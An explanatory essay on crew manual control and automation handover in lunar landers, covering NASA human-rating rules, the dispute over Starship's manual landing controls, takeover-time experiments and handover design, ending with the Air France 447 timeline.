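When nobody responds, an action that needs approval does not happen, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead. The lander should start braking at an estimated height of 750 m, which leaves a margin of 300 m, or 10 seconds at 30 m/s. If braking had to wait for approval, a crew who took 10 seconds to respond would use up the whole margin. Braking should therefore start unless someone vetoes it. The engine should be cut only if someone approves it, because cutting it too early is far more harmful than cutting it too late.

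Retargeting works only while the lander has time to move sideways. If it tilts by 10° while its engine supports its weight, it gains about 0.29 m/s of sideways speed each second, and it must lose that speed before touchdown. With 60 seconds left it can move about 260 m, but with 20 seconds left only about 29 m. The choice of landing point matters near the lunar south pole because slopes there reach 20°, while NASA's tilt requirement for its new landers is only 8°, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*.

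Switching off an automatic function can be hard. The crew near Bilbao disabled the stall protection only indirectly, by switching off an air data unit.

### NASA's human-rating rules

Human rating is NASA's process for establishing that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) contains the current technical rules, which were carried over unchanged from an older directive. It defines manual control as the crew's ability to "bypass automation in order to exert direct control".

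The crew must be able to steer both the flight path and the attitude by hand. NASA calls a separate flight control system the "most robust" way to provide this, because it bypasses failures in the vehicle's guidance, navigation and control. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command any path the vehicle can fly. A menu of options from the guidance software is "not a valid implementation of manual control", so a lander that only let its crew choose from a list of landing points would not meet the requirement.

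NASA also requires that pilots rate the vehicle's handling between 1 and 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale (1 is excellent, 10 is uncontrollable) when the controls are working properly. Pilots must also have displays, video or windows good enough to fly by, and engineers must verify these in a cockpit.

A separate rule requires that the crew be able to override automatic aborts, configuration changes and mode changes, as long as the switch to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event".

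The options for taking control change during a flight. NASA does not require manual control for roughly the first 100,000 ft (30 km) of a launch from Earth if the limits on heating and structural loads are so tight that a pilot could only follow the computed path. The crew and the ground must still each be able to start an abort, and the software must start one automatically when it detects an impending disaster.

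In orbit or on the way to the Moon, there is usually time to use all seven powers. During docking, a crew must at least be able to tell an approaching uncrewed vehicle to hold, continue or break away. A spacecraft under a passive parachute cannot be steered. In a lunar descent, retargeting becomes less useful near the ground, and an abort may come too late. NASA aims to have an abort available throughout the descent but leaves the actual coverage to each programme.

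### The dispute over SpaceX's lunar lander

SpaceX and Blue Origin are building landers for NASA's Artemis programme, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon in 2028. The companies are responsible for meeting the technical requirements, but NASA is ultimately responsible for the crew's safety, according to *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, by NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

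In March 2026 the OIG reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the lunar version of Starship met the manual control requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that the auditors also found that NASA's tracking of this risk showed "a worsening trend". Their main concern was the approaching critical design review, after which changes become slow and costly. They warned that without an agreement by then, the review might "lock in automation as the only available landing method", and SpaceX might then request a waiver to stay on schedule.

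NASA had already granted SpaceX a manual control waiver for Crew Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. But SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before the first crew boarded, and the lunar Starship will have no comparable flight record.

The OIG recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers. NASA agreed, but this does not commit it to any particular decision about Starship. Blue Origin had not yet made "key decisions" about manual control. According to New Space Economy, NASA staff had helped the companies with manual control design, so the disagreement did not come from a lack of contact.

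The auditors called manual control part of an "essential crew survival strategy" and pointed to Apollo, ArcaMax reports. Crews used manual control in all six Moon landings, according to *The Mars Tax*, an opinion piece in The Space Review that is critical of Starship. That is a strong precedent for letting a person choose where and how to land. It is weaker evidence for a separate control path, because Apollo commanders still steered through the guidance computer, which turned their stick movements into thruster firings.

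SpaceX's reasoning is harder to establish. *NASA and SpaceX remain at odds over Starship's manual lunar landing controls* (2026) quotes the audit's mention of the company's "stated acknowledgment and commitment" to meeting the requirement, but this does not make clear how much control SpaceX thinks is enough. NASA's wording leaves some room for argument. If software limits the commands sent from a stick, the design might meet the minimum or amount to a menu, depending on how tight the limits are. It is unclear whether this is the point in dispute.

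The disagreement continued after the audit, and in May NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* still described it in the present tense. New Space Economy lists Blue Origin's critical design review as likely in July 2026 and SpaceX's in August, so the best time to change either design may have passed. In October, Creech listed crew-in-the-loop testing, apparently of SpaceX's lander, in *NASA's Human Landing System*, but such tests can involve the crew without giving them the final say.

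Both designs still matter because NASA will not choose between the landers until testing makes the choice obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). NASA plans to test docking in Earth orbit on Artemis III in 2027, but as of June the astronauts were not going to enter Starship, according to Jatan.space's *Artemis III, test like you won't fly?*. The first crew to use Starship's controls in space could therefore be the crew that lands in it.

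### Four premises behind manual control

The argument for manual control needs four things to be true in the same emergency:

1. The automation has failed in a way its designers did not foresee.
2. The crew notice.
3. They can act in time.
4. Their controls and instruments do not share the fault.

If each of the last three conditions held independently in 80 percent of such failures, manual control would save the lander in only about half of them (0.8³ = 0.51).

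The first premise is well supported. NASA acknowledges that engineers can rarely prove complex software has no hazardous behaviour, so it requires a way to limit the damage. Hitomi, Schiaparelli and ispace's first lander all followed their designers' rules in situations those rules did not fit.

People are less certain to notice. ispace's controllers did not, but if the ground was lit, someone aboard with a window would probably have seen that it was still far below.

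The time available to take control varies even more. Hitomi's controllers had hours, but an astronaut aboard Schiaparelli would have had only seconds. Experiments with pilots and drivers give some idea of how long people need. Practice also matters. In a 2025 report cited by The Space Review, the US Government Accountability Office warned that delays to Starship could leave astronauts without enough time or facilities to train on its controls. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, the test pilot Mike Carriker recommends giving pilots the same capability as the automatic system and encouraging them to fly by hand, so that they recognise the situation when the automation disengages.

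The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook, because a stick can work perfectly and still depend on the faulty estimate.

| What the stick sets | What the software supplies | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed over the ground and rate of descent | Estimated velocity and attitude | The lander drifts when the crew command a hover |
| Tilt and thrust | Estimated attitude | The lander leans when the crew command it upright |
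| Thruster firings and thrust | No estimate | The crew have to stop every rotation themselves |

Suppose the estimated attitude is wrong by 5° and the crew command the example lander to stay upright. It leans by 5°, and its sideways speed grows by 0.14 m/s each second. After 20 seconds it is moving at 2.8 m/s sideways and has drifted 28 m. If the software calculates speed from the accelerometers and the same wrong attitude, the display still shows no sideways motion. A pilot can correct the drift by looking at the ground but not by relying on the display.

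A false height is just as dangerous. Suppose the filter accepts a faulty altimeter, and the display reads 2,994 m when the true height is 2,400 m. The crew take over and plan to start braking when the display reads 750 m. By then the true height is only 156 m. They need 450 m to stop, so they hit the surface at about 24 m/s, even though the controls responded correctly to their commands.

A person taking manual control needs a separate path to the engine and a source of information independent of the automation, such as a window, an unprocessed camera image or a second kind of altimeter. Even different backup systems can fail together if they share a power route. NASA gives the example of several whose power runs through one conduit, so cutting it disables them all.

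### When manual control makes things worse

Some tasks are too fast or too intricate for a person. NASA assumes in its rules that a crew member could not operate the individual valves that feed an engine, though a throttle could combine them into one control. Software is also well suited to quick decisions that have a clear criterion and a prepared alternative. In November 2026 a returning Starship booster lost engine thrust too soon. Its guidance system calculated that the booster was out of position for the launch tower to catch it and diverted it towards the Gulf of Mexico (Greenwood, 2026, *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*).

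An override also creates new ways to fail. The extra controls can break, and someone can use them by mistake or at the wrong moment. A person and an autopilot can also give conflicting commands. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) describes an airliner that pitched violently, with a load of 2.3 g, and then oscillated, injuring four people in the cabin. Investigators found several cases of pilots grabbing the controls while the autopilot was still connected, although they had been trained that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at a time. The US rule *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329* now addresses part of this problem by requiring that an automatic throttle not create a hazard when the crew push the levers against it.

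Whether manual control helps overall depends on how reliable the automation is. Suppose the crew save half of the landings in which the automation fails. Suppose they also take over unnecessarily in one in 200 of the landings it would have completed safely, and lose the lander in 5 percent of those takeovers, or about one landing in 4,000. Manual control then saves more landers than it loses only if the automation fails in more than about one landing in 2,000.

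| Automation fails | Landers saved by manual control | Landers lost to needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 500 landings | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Once in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

With these invented figures, manual control saves more landers than it loses if the automation fails more than once in 2,000 landings. A company could be right that its automation fails less often than that, but showing it with 95 percent confidence from flights alone would take about 6,000 consecutive landings without a failure. SpaceX's contract requires one uncrewed landing before the crewed one.

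Spaceflight Now reports that NASA's threshold for losing a crew during lunar operations is about 1 in 40, from all causes. If automation failures during landing made up even a fiftieth of that risk, they would reach the break-even rate in the table. The evidence therefore favours manual control for a new lander, provided the crew have independent instruments and enough training. The balance could change after many successful landings, just as Crew Dragon's years of cargo flights made a waiver easier to justify.

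### When software should refuse a command

NASA requires a spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent action by any operator, including people in control centres, even after a single system failure. Hitomi had no such protection against the wrong thruster settings that its operators uploaded. To meet the requirement, software sometimes has to reject a command or prompt the operator to confirm it.

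Software may reject a correct command because of false data, as the flight computers did on Qantas flight 72 and near Bilbao.

A sensible rule is for the software to refuse a command only if it would be disastrous under every explanation the software has not ruled out. If someone on the example lander presses the engine cut-off by accident, the software can safely refuse, because both height readings put the lander far above the ground. If the crew order the lander to start braking now, the software has no good reason to overrule them, because the sources disagree about whether that is too early.

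The operator should be able to override even a well-founded refusal, because every sensor could be wrong. The software could obey a second, deliberate action, such as lifting a cover and holding down a switch for 2 seconds. The lander would fall 60 m in that time. This delay is tolerable for an engine cut-off but not always for an abort, so an abort command should take effect at once, with a guarded switch to prevent accidental activation.

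NASA's limit on overrides raises the same problem. If the flight software determines whether switching to manual control would be catastrophic, a corrupted estimate could lock the crew out just when they need to take over. It would be safer to define the forbidden periods before launch, using conditions that are hard to mistake, such as the phase of flight.

### When the crew and the ground disagree

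NASA lets both the crew and ground controllers start an abort during launch because they will probably have more information than the automatic system. Its rules do not rank one group above the other.

Suppose the crew and the controllers each wrongly call for an abort in 2 percent of good landings and miss 20 percent of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can order an abort, they will abandon about 4 percent of good landings and continue with 4 percent of bad ones. If both have to agree, they will abandon 0.04 percent of good landings but continue with 36 percent of bad ones.

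Letting either the crew or the ground stop the flight makes sense where stopping is safe, as it usually is before a descent begins or while a vehicle waits outside a docking zone. It makes less sense near the lunar surface, where an abort has its own risks. The crew and the ground may also make the same mistake, since both often rely on the same state estimate.

Controllers have more people and more data, which helps when there is time to use them. The technicians who advised the crew near Bilbao found the cause, but it took them most of an hour and they made a wrong suggestion first. A lander's crew may have less than a minute, and the signal delay uses up part of that. NASA also requires a crewed spacecraft to perform its life-preserving functions without help from Earth, and it could not do so if the crew needed permission from Earth to save themselves.

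For the example lander, a reasonable rule would let either the commander or mission control call off the landing before the descent begins. After that, the commander would choose between landing and aborting, even if mission control disagreed.

The exception is when the crew can't respond. NASA requires remote control where it would prevent a catastrophe, so mission control should be able to order an abort if the crew are unconscious. The lander then has to distinguish an unconscious crew from a busy one. It could sound a tone when the command arrives and abort unless someone aboard presses a button within 5 seconds. The lander would fall 150 m in that time, so mission control would have to send the command early enough to allow for the drop.

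## How well people take over: the experiments

The commander of the example lander may have the authority to choose between landing and aborting but not enough time to do so. Someone aboard has to notice that the two height readings differ, understand what that could mean, decide what to do and do it. The times below are invented for a crew that hears a warning tone.

| Step | In the example lander | Time | Height lost |
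|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Look at the two heights when the tone sounds | 2 s | 60 m |
| Understand | Work out that either source could be wrong | 20 s | 600 m |
| Decide | Choose to abort | 8 s | 240 m |
| Act | Start the abort and check that the engine responds | 5 s | 150 m |

The total is 35 seconds, which is within the 55 seconds before the lander has to start braking. Without the tone, the crew might take 25 seconds to notice, which would bring the total to 58 seconds. Braking would then begin before they had chosen.

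People don't always take these steps in order, and they often reach for the controls before they know what is wrong. A pilot can grip the stick 2 seconds after a tone without knowing which height is right. Driving researchers usually record a takeover when the driver turns the steering wheel by 2° or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready hardly varied with the situation, so the movement may be largely a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore prefer to time the driver's first conscious input, but researchers usually identify that input by the same 2° or 10 percent threshold, which a startled jerk of the wheel would also meet.

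### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest. The operator then spends most of the time watching, and takes over only when something has gone wrong and the work is at its hardest.

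Meanwhile the operator's skill fades. A practised plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while someone out of practice overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. That person then can't easily tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings.

Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The lander's crew have 100 seconds at most. Bainbridge adds that nobody can effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. That limit matters more during the days of coasting than in the last minutes of the descent.

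Bainbridge recommended regular practice by hand or in a simulator, alarms for rare events, and fully automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds. Operators also need to learn general strategies, because a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Reliable automation gives people little practice on the job, so operators of the most successful systems may need the most training.

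Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and examples from industry but did not run an experiment. Later researchers have tested parts of her argument, including in simulated lunar landings.

### Switching to manual control during a lunar landing

Hainley, Duda and colleagues (2013), in *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions*, studied what happens when a pilot takes over from an autopilot on the way down. Thirteen people with flight simulator experience each flew 24 approaches in a simulator of Altair, a lunar lander that NASA planned but never built. Each approach began on autopilot and then switched to one of three modes:

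- The pilot controlled pitch (the nose-up or nose-down angle), and the software did the rest.
- The pilot controlled pitch, roll and yaw, and the software managed the rate of descent.
- The pilot controlled all three angles and also adjusted the rate of descent in steps.

A guidance display showed the pilots how to steer. On half the approaches the landing point moved at the moment of the switch, so they also had to correct the lander's path.

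The researchers measured workload with a rating scale and with the time pilots took to respond to a small side task. To track situation awareness, they had the pilots call out altitude, fuel and features of the terrain. Hainley (2011), in *Lunar landing*, the thesis behind the article, gives these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workload rating | Lowest before the switch and highest during it, for every pilot |
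| Response to the side task | Significantly slower after the switch |
| Accuracy of the callouts | Significantly lower after the switch |
| Pitch error, new landing point | Larger than with the original landing point (p = 0.0005) |
| Pitch error, original landing point | Grew with the difficulty of the manual mode (p = 0.025) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. Workload rose and callout accuracy fell in proportion to the number of axes the pilot flew by hand.

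Conditions in this experiment were easier than in an emergency. The pilots had trained for the switch, nothing had failed, and a reliable display showed them where to steer. They still lost track of altitude and fuel just after taking control. Part of the difficulty came from Altair's large inertia, which made it slow to respond, so a more responsive lander might be easier to take over.

This suggests that the example lander's crew should diagnose as much as they can before anyone takes manual control. A commander who takes over first and then tries to work out which height is right will be doing the hardest thinking when their workload is highest.

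### Noticing a failure during the descent

Kaderka (2014), in *Experiments and a model of pilot system failure detection*, added the task of looking for faults, which Hainley's pilots didn't have. Fourteen experienced aircraft pilots flew a NASA lunar landing simulator and reported when a thruster stuck on, the guidance display became noisy or fuel began to leak. Their workload rose and their situation awareness fell with each extra axis they controlled, and both worsened further when they had to watch for failures. Detection time depended on the kind of failure and on how many axes the pilot was flying. Motion in the simulator made no difference, even for failures that the pilots could have felt.

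In a second experiment, Kaderka tracked the eyes of 12 pilots. Before reporting a failure, the pilots looked longer at the instruments that showed signs of it. Kaderka concluded that pilots first notice a reading that doesn't fit and then watch the instrument to confirm the failure. After the switch to manual control, the pilots looked more at the instruments they needed for steering but were no quicker to detect failures that appeared on them, so using a height reading to steer is evidently different from checking whether it is right.

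In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez tested two failures. One was close to the example lander's: a faulty radar added noise to the displayed altitude, and the guidance used the noisy values. The other was a stuck thruster. Ten pilots each flew 32 test landings, half on autopilot and half by hand. Five pilots had a failure in a quarter of their landings, and the other five in three quarters.

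| Result | Failures in 25% of landings | Failures in 75% of landings |
|---|---|---|
| Failures correctly identified, autopilot | 83% | 93% |
| Failures correctly identified, manual control | 78% | 92% |
| False alarms, autopilot | 12% | 13% |
| False alarms, manual control | 26% | 15% |

Pilots who experienced more failures were better at distinguishing them from normal flight (p = 0.048). The level of automation had no significant effect, but with ten pilots the experiment could easily have missed one.

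Real failures are much rarer than one landing in four, so crews may do worse than either group. False alarms are also a concern. If a crew took over needlessly in 12 percent of healthy landings, instead of the one in 200 used in the earlier break-even calculation, and the other figures stayed the same, manual control would be worthwhile only if the automation failed more than once in 83 landings, instead of once in 2,000. The 12 percent figure probably exaggerates the risk, because the pilots had trained with failures in half their landings and could report one by pulling a trigger, but the calculation shows that the case for manual control depends heavily on how rarely crews take over needlessly.

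An older result seems to conflict with these. In a 1982 experiment that Marquez and Ramirez describe, Kessel and Wickens found that people steering a system noticed changes in its behaviour sooner than people watching an autopilot steer it. The type of failure may explain the difference. Someone steering can sense that a vehicle is responding differently, but a fuel leak or a false height doesn't change how the stick responds. Flying the example lander by hand would therefore do little to reveal the 600 m disagreement, and would leave the pilot less attention for the display that shows it.

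### Out of the loop

Researchers call a person who has been watching instead of controlling "out of the loop". In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. The amount of awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working things out to passively receiving answers.

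An experiment with a simulated space robotic arm gave a similar result. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li, Wickens and colleagues had 36 people move the arm to set positions. Automation recommended camera views and helped control the arm's path, doing more of the work in some conditions than in others. More automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload as long as it worked. But when the path control or the hazard-avoidance system failed, heavier automation led to severe drops in performance. The researchers preferred a medium degree of automation.

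Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in 2014. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one from least to most automated and compared that order with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings always agree, and −1 means they are always opposite.

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
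|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation improved performance in normal operation but worsened it after a failure. The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that spanned this change, the degree of automation correlated with performance at +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure. The second figure appears to rest on only two experiments, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. The correlations are also based on rankings, so they don't measure how many seconds or errors a failure adds.

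Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because they consider such systems' behaviour essentially unpredictable. That is a good reason not to derive a specific lander design from an average correlation, but a weaker objection to the general pattern, which also appears in the robotic arm experiment.

### Skill after months in space

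Crews can lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge described, and also because their bodies have adapted to weightlessness. NASA (2024) summarises tests in which astronauts back from the International Space Station did worse in a driving simulation and in a test that combined tracking a target with a second task. Control groups did not show similar deficits after a matching gap between sessions or after 30 hours of sleep restriction, so lack of practice and tiredness are unlikely to explain most of the decline.

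The astronauts took the tests more than 24 hours after landing, so their performance at touchdown may have been worse. But they had spent months in orbit, while a crew flying to the Moon may be weightless for only days before the descent. Driving on Earth also differs from landing in lunar gravity.

NASA is preparing a more direct test, which will compare astronauts' performance in a landing simulator before and after a stay on the station. Part of it is a tablet task that McDonnell, Weiss and colleagues describe in *Supervisory Control with Dual Tasking in Post G-Transition Vehicle Landings*. The astronaut memorises a map of the landing site, then watches an automatic approach that starts 1,200 m up. In some runs the navigation is off by 25 m, and the astronaut has to notice from the camera view that the lander is heading for the wrong place and divert it. The astronaut must also monitor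 four gauges and a communications light throughout.

This task resembles the example lander's problem more closely than most takeover experiments do, because the automation reports high confidence in a wrong answer and the evidence against that answer comes from outside the automation. Researchers also record why the astronaut diverted, so they can distinguish a correct diagnosis from a lucky move.

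### How fast drivers take over

By far the most data come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how much a single change altered the average within a study.

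| Change | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |

The last two rows come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

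Drivers who have more time to take over use more of it, to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Several of the studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A slower takeover can therefore be better, and a designer who aimed only for the shortest takeover time could end up with a worse system.

An average also doesn't show how slow the slowest people are, and they matter most for safety. In one experiment in Liang's review, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 100 would take more than about 9.6 seconds. The example lander falls 108 m in the average time and 289 m in the slower one, which is nearly all of the 300 m margin for braking. The average usually excludes drivers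 who never respond, so the true tail is longer.

Recent work focuses more on what happens after the driver's first movement. Liang and colleagues calculated from ten earlier studies that drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over, and that the researchers in those studies recommended giving them a further 6 seconds. Liang and colleagues suggest allowing an extra two to three times the takeover time and using a system that adjusts the warning to the driver and the situation. If the request comes too early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

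The 6-second figure may be too low. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those experiments could not show whether more time would have helped. The review refines the earlier findings. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier studies as divided even on whether partial automation changes a driver's workload.

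### From drivers and students to trained crews

Astronauts should take over faster than most of these drivers, because they practise, know that a failure is possible, and are not reading or watching a film during a descent. Drivers became a second faster after a single takeover. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. Those drivers were presumably test drivers who were watching the road.

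But a driver's problem is usually easier to understand. The driver can see a stopped car through the windscreen and already knows how to brake and steer. The lander's crew have to choose between two plausible heights, possibly in darkness, in a vehicle that few people have ever flown. Driver data therefore probably overestimate how long a crew would take to move, and greatly underestimate how long they would take to understand the problem.

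Expertise may not prevent the loss of awareness either. Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined. The three with experts showed much the same trade-off between performance in normal operation and performance when the automation failed, though three is too few to rule out a benefit. None of the experiments gave people practice with automation failures beforehand, as an astronaut's simulator sessions would. The lunar landing studies are a better guide for crews because they used pilots or people with simulator experience. However, each had fewer than 15 participants, who knew which failures to expect or that a switch was coming.

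A trained person who takes over in time may still choose no better than the software. *Examination of Human Performance during Lunar Landing* (Chua, Feigh and Braun, 2010) uses experimental data to compare pilots' choices of landing site with those of an automated system. The pilots matched or outperformed the system in only 18 percent of the relevant cases, and they used more fuel.

### What designers can change

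More warning time has the clearest benefit, but a lander can't always provide it. Switching on the altimeter at a greater height would help the example crew more than a faster alarm. At 30 m/s, each extra 300 m of height gives them 10 more seconds to understand the disagreement, while replacing a light with a tone might save one or two.

Crews should practice with more failures than they will meet in flight. Marquez and Ramirez recommend training with frequent failures and then testing at both high and low failure rates, because a pilot who expects a failure in every session may miss one when failures are rare. Sessions with no failures would also show how often crews take over unnecessarily.

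The evidence on partial involvement is more complicated than the advice to "keep people in the loop". Making decisions seems to preserve awareness, while steering by hand uses up attention. Onnasch and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failures matters. For a lander, the lunar experiments favour giving the crew a part in the decisions and leaving most of the steering to the software until the crew need to take over. The crew could, for example, compare the heights at set points in the descent and say aloud whether they still agree. Nobody has shown that this routine works, so it would need testing in a simulator.

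Information shown before the alarm can let people do part of the work while the situation is calmer. In Kunze's fog experiment, drivers with a continuous uncertainty display took over more safely. If the lander's crew had already been watching the gap between the two height readings, they might need 5 seconds to understand the problem after the tone instead of 20. The takeover would then take 20 seconds instead of 35, and the lander would be 450 m higher at the end of it.

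## How control is handed back in flight

The crew of the example lander may need 35 seconds after a warning tone to choose and start an abort. The way the software hands over control can shorten or lengthen that time. If the software simply disconnects, the crew have to steady the lander while still working out what has failed.

### The steps of a handover

A sound handover to the lander's crew could go like this:

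1. The software alerts the crew as soon as the conflict has lasted long enough to rule out a stray reading.
2. The display shows the reason and the disputed readings: "Heights differ. Altimeter 3,000 m, estimate 2,400 m."
3. The software keeps the lander upright at a steady speed and starts no new manoeuvre.
4. It offers control of something specific, such as tilt and thrust, or only the choice between landing and aborting.
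5. A crew member accepts by pressing a button and saying "I have control".
6. Control passes without a sudden change in tilt or thrust.
7. The display shows who is flying and which functions are still automatic, and the other crew member repeats it aloud.
8. If nobody accepts in time, the software carries out a fallback that the crew know in advance.

The software keeps flying the lander until someone accepts control. A touch on the stick is a poor sign of acceptance, because it may be only a reflex. A crew who take control without being offered it still need a smooth transfer and a clear display of who is flying.

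Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, built several of these steps into a robot arm that tightens bolts on pipes. The software brings the arm to a safe state before it switches between automatic and manual control. The operator then turns a hand-held stylus until it points the same way as the tool before connecting the two. In 20 trials with a failed bolt driver, the operator finished the job under manual control 19 times. In the other trial the arm hit itself without the operator noticing, although the screen showed the arm's posture. One experienced operator did all the trials. A falling lander would be a much harder test because it can't stop and wait as an arm can.

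### A time budget for the lander

The time budget should start from the lower height, 2,400 m, which leaves 80 seconds to the surface. The times for the software and the crew are invented.

| Use of the time | Seconds | Time since the conflict appeared | Estimated height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software confirms that the conflict is lasting | 2 | 2 s | 2,340 m |
| Software makes its own checks | 13 | 15 s | 1,950 m |
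| Crew notice the request | 2 | 17 s | 1,890 m |
| Crew understand the problem | 20 | 37 s | 1,290 m |
| Crew decide | 8 | 45 s | 1,050 m |
| Abort starts and the engine responds | 5 | 50 s | 900 m |
| Reserve | 5 | 55 s | 750 m |
| Height needed to stop, at the present speed | 25 | 80 s | 0 m |

The software therefore has to prompt the crew to choose within 15 seconds, even if its checks are unfinished. If the crew have not chosen by 50 seconds, it has to start the abort itself, because the engine may take 5 seconds to respond. If the fuel reserve is large enough, the software could instead brake for the lower height at 55 seconds.

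Accepting the handover should not stop the countdown. A crew member might press the button at 20 seconds and still be discussing the two heights at 50. The software should cancel the automatic abort only if the crew choose to land.

If the conflict appears lower down, there may be no time to ask the crew. The time needed to confirm the conflict, the crew's 35 seconds, the reserve and the final 25 seconds add up to 67 seconds, or 2,010 m of descent. If the estimated height is below 2,010 m, the software should start the fallback at once, tell the crew and let them cancel it. If the crew have been watching the gap between the heights and need only 20 seconds, this limit drops to 1,560 m.

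Designers should base these figures on slow crews, not average ones. If a slow crew took 30 seconds to understand the problem, the software would have to ask after 5 seconds to keep the same reserve. That would leave it 3 seconds for its own checks.

### Why control can jump

Many controllers store a running total of past errors, which lets them remove a small, lasting error. The stored value can cause a jump when the automation comes back on. Suppose the lander's software controls its descent with this rule:

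throttle = stored value + 1% × (actual rate of descent − target rate)

The rates are in metres per second. The software also changes the stored value by 0.1 percentage points each second for every 1 m/s of error. In a steady descent at 30 m/s, the error is zero, so the stored value alone sets the throttle needed to support the lander's weight, say 40 percent of full throttle.

Now the commander takes over and slows the descent to 20 m/s, but the controller keeps running with its old target of 30 m/s. The error is −10 m/s, so the stored value falls by one percentage point a second and reaches 20 percent after 20 seconds. If the commander then switches the automation back on, the error subtracts another 10 points and the throttle drops from 40 percent to 10. The lander starts to descend faster, gaining about 1.2 m/s each second.

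The remedy, called bumpless transfer, is to match the controller to the vehicle's current state before the switch. While the commander is flying, the software sets its target to the actual rate of descent and its stored value to the actual throttle. When the automation comes back on, it commands 40 percent throttle, the same setting the commander was using. It can then move gradually to a new target.

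A switch to manual control can also cause a jump. If the hand throttle is at 60 percent while the software is commanding 40, the thrust rises by half. To prevent this, a motor can move the lever to follow the automatic command, or the software can respond only to lever movements made after the transfer. The software could also block the transfer until the two settings match, as with the stylus that guides the bolting robot, but lining up a lever wastes time in an emergency.

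A smooth transfer also preserves any mistake in the last command. If the software was holding a 5° lean because of a false attitude estimate, the lander will keep leaning after the commander takes over. The display should therefore show the tilt and thrust the commander inherits.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when someone is wrong about which mode a system is in or what that mode does. Releasing the example lander's stick could bring the craft to a hover in one mode and hold its current tilt in another. Suppose the commander tilts it by 10° to avoid a boulder, then lets go, expecting it to stop. In the second mode, it stays tilted and gains another 2.9 m/s of sideways speed over the next 10 seconds.

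Designers can reduce the risk by having fewer modes and making the stick do the same thing in all of them. The display should show the current mode where the pilot is already looking. The software needs to alert the crew when it changes modes by itself, because they aren't expecting it. A sensor conflict can cause such a change during a handover, when the crew have the least attention to spare.

### Air France 447

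On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 ft with 228 people aboard. According to the official French inquiry, BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, and the copilot in the right-hand seat was in charge of the controls.

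| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The flying copilot said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up |
| 11 s | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The airspeed on the left display became correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning began |
| About 1 min | All three displayed airspeeds agreed |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returned |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea |

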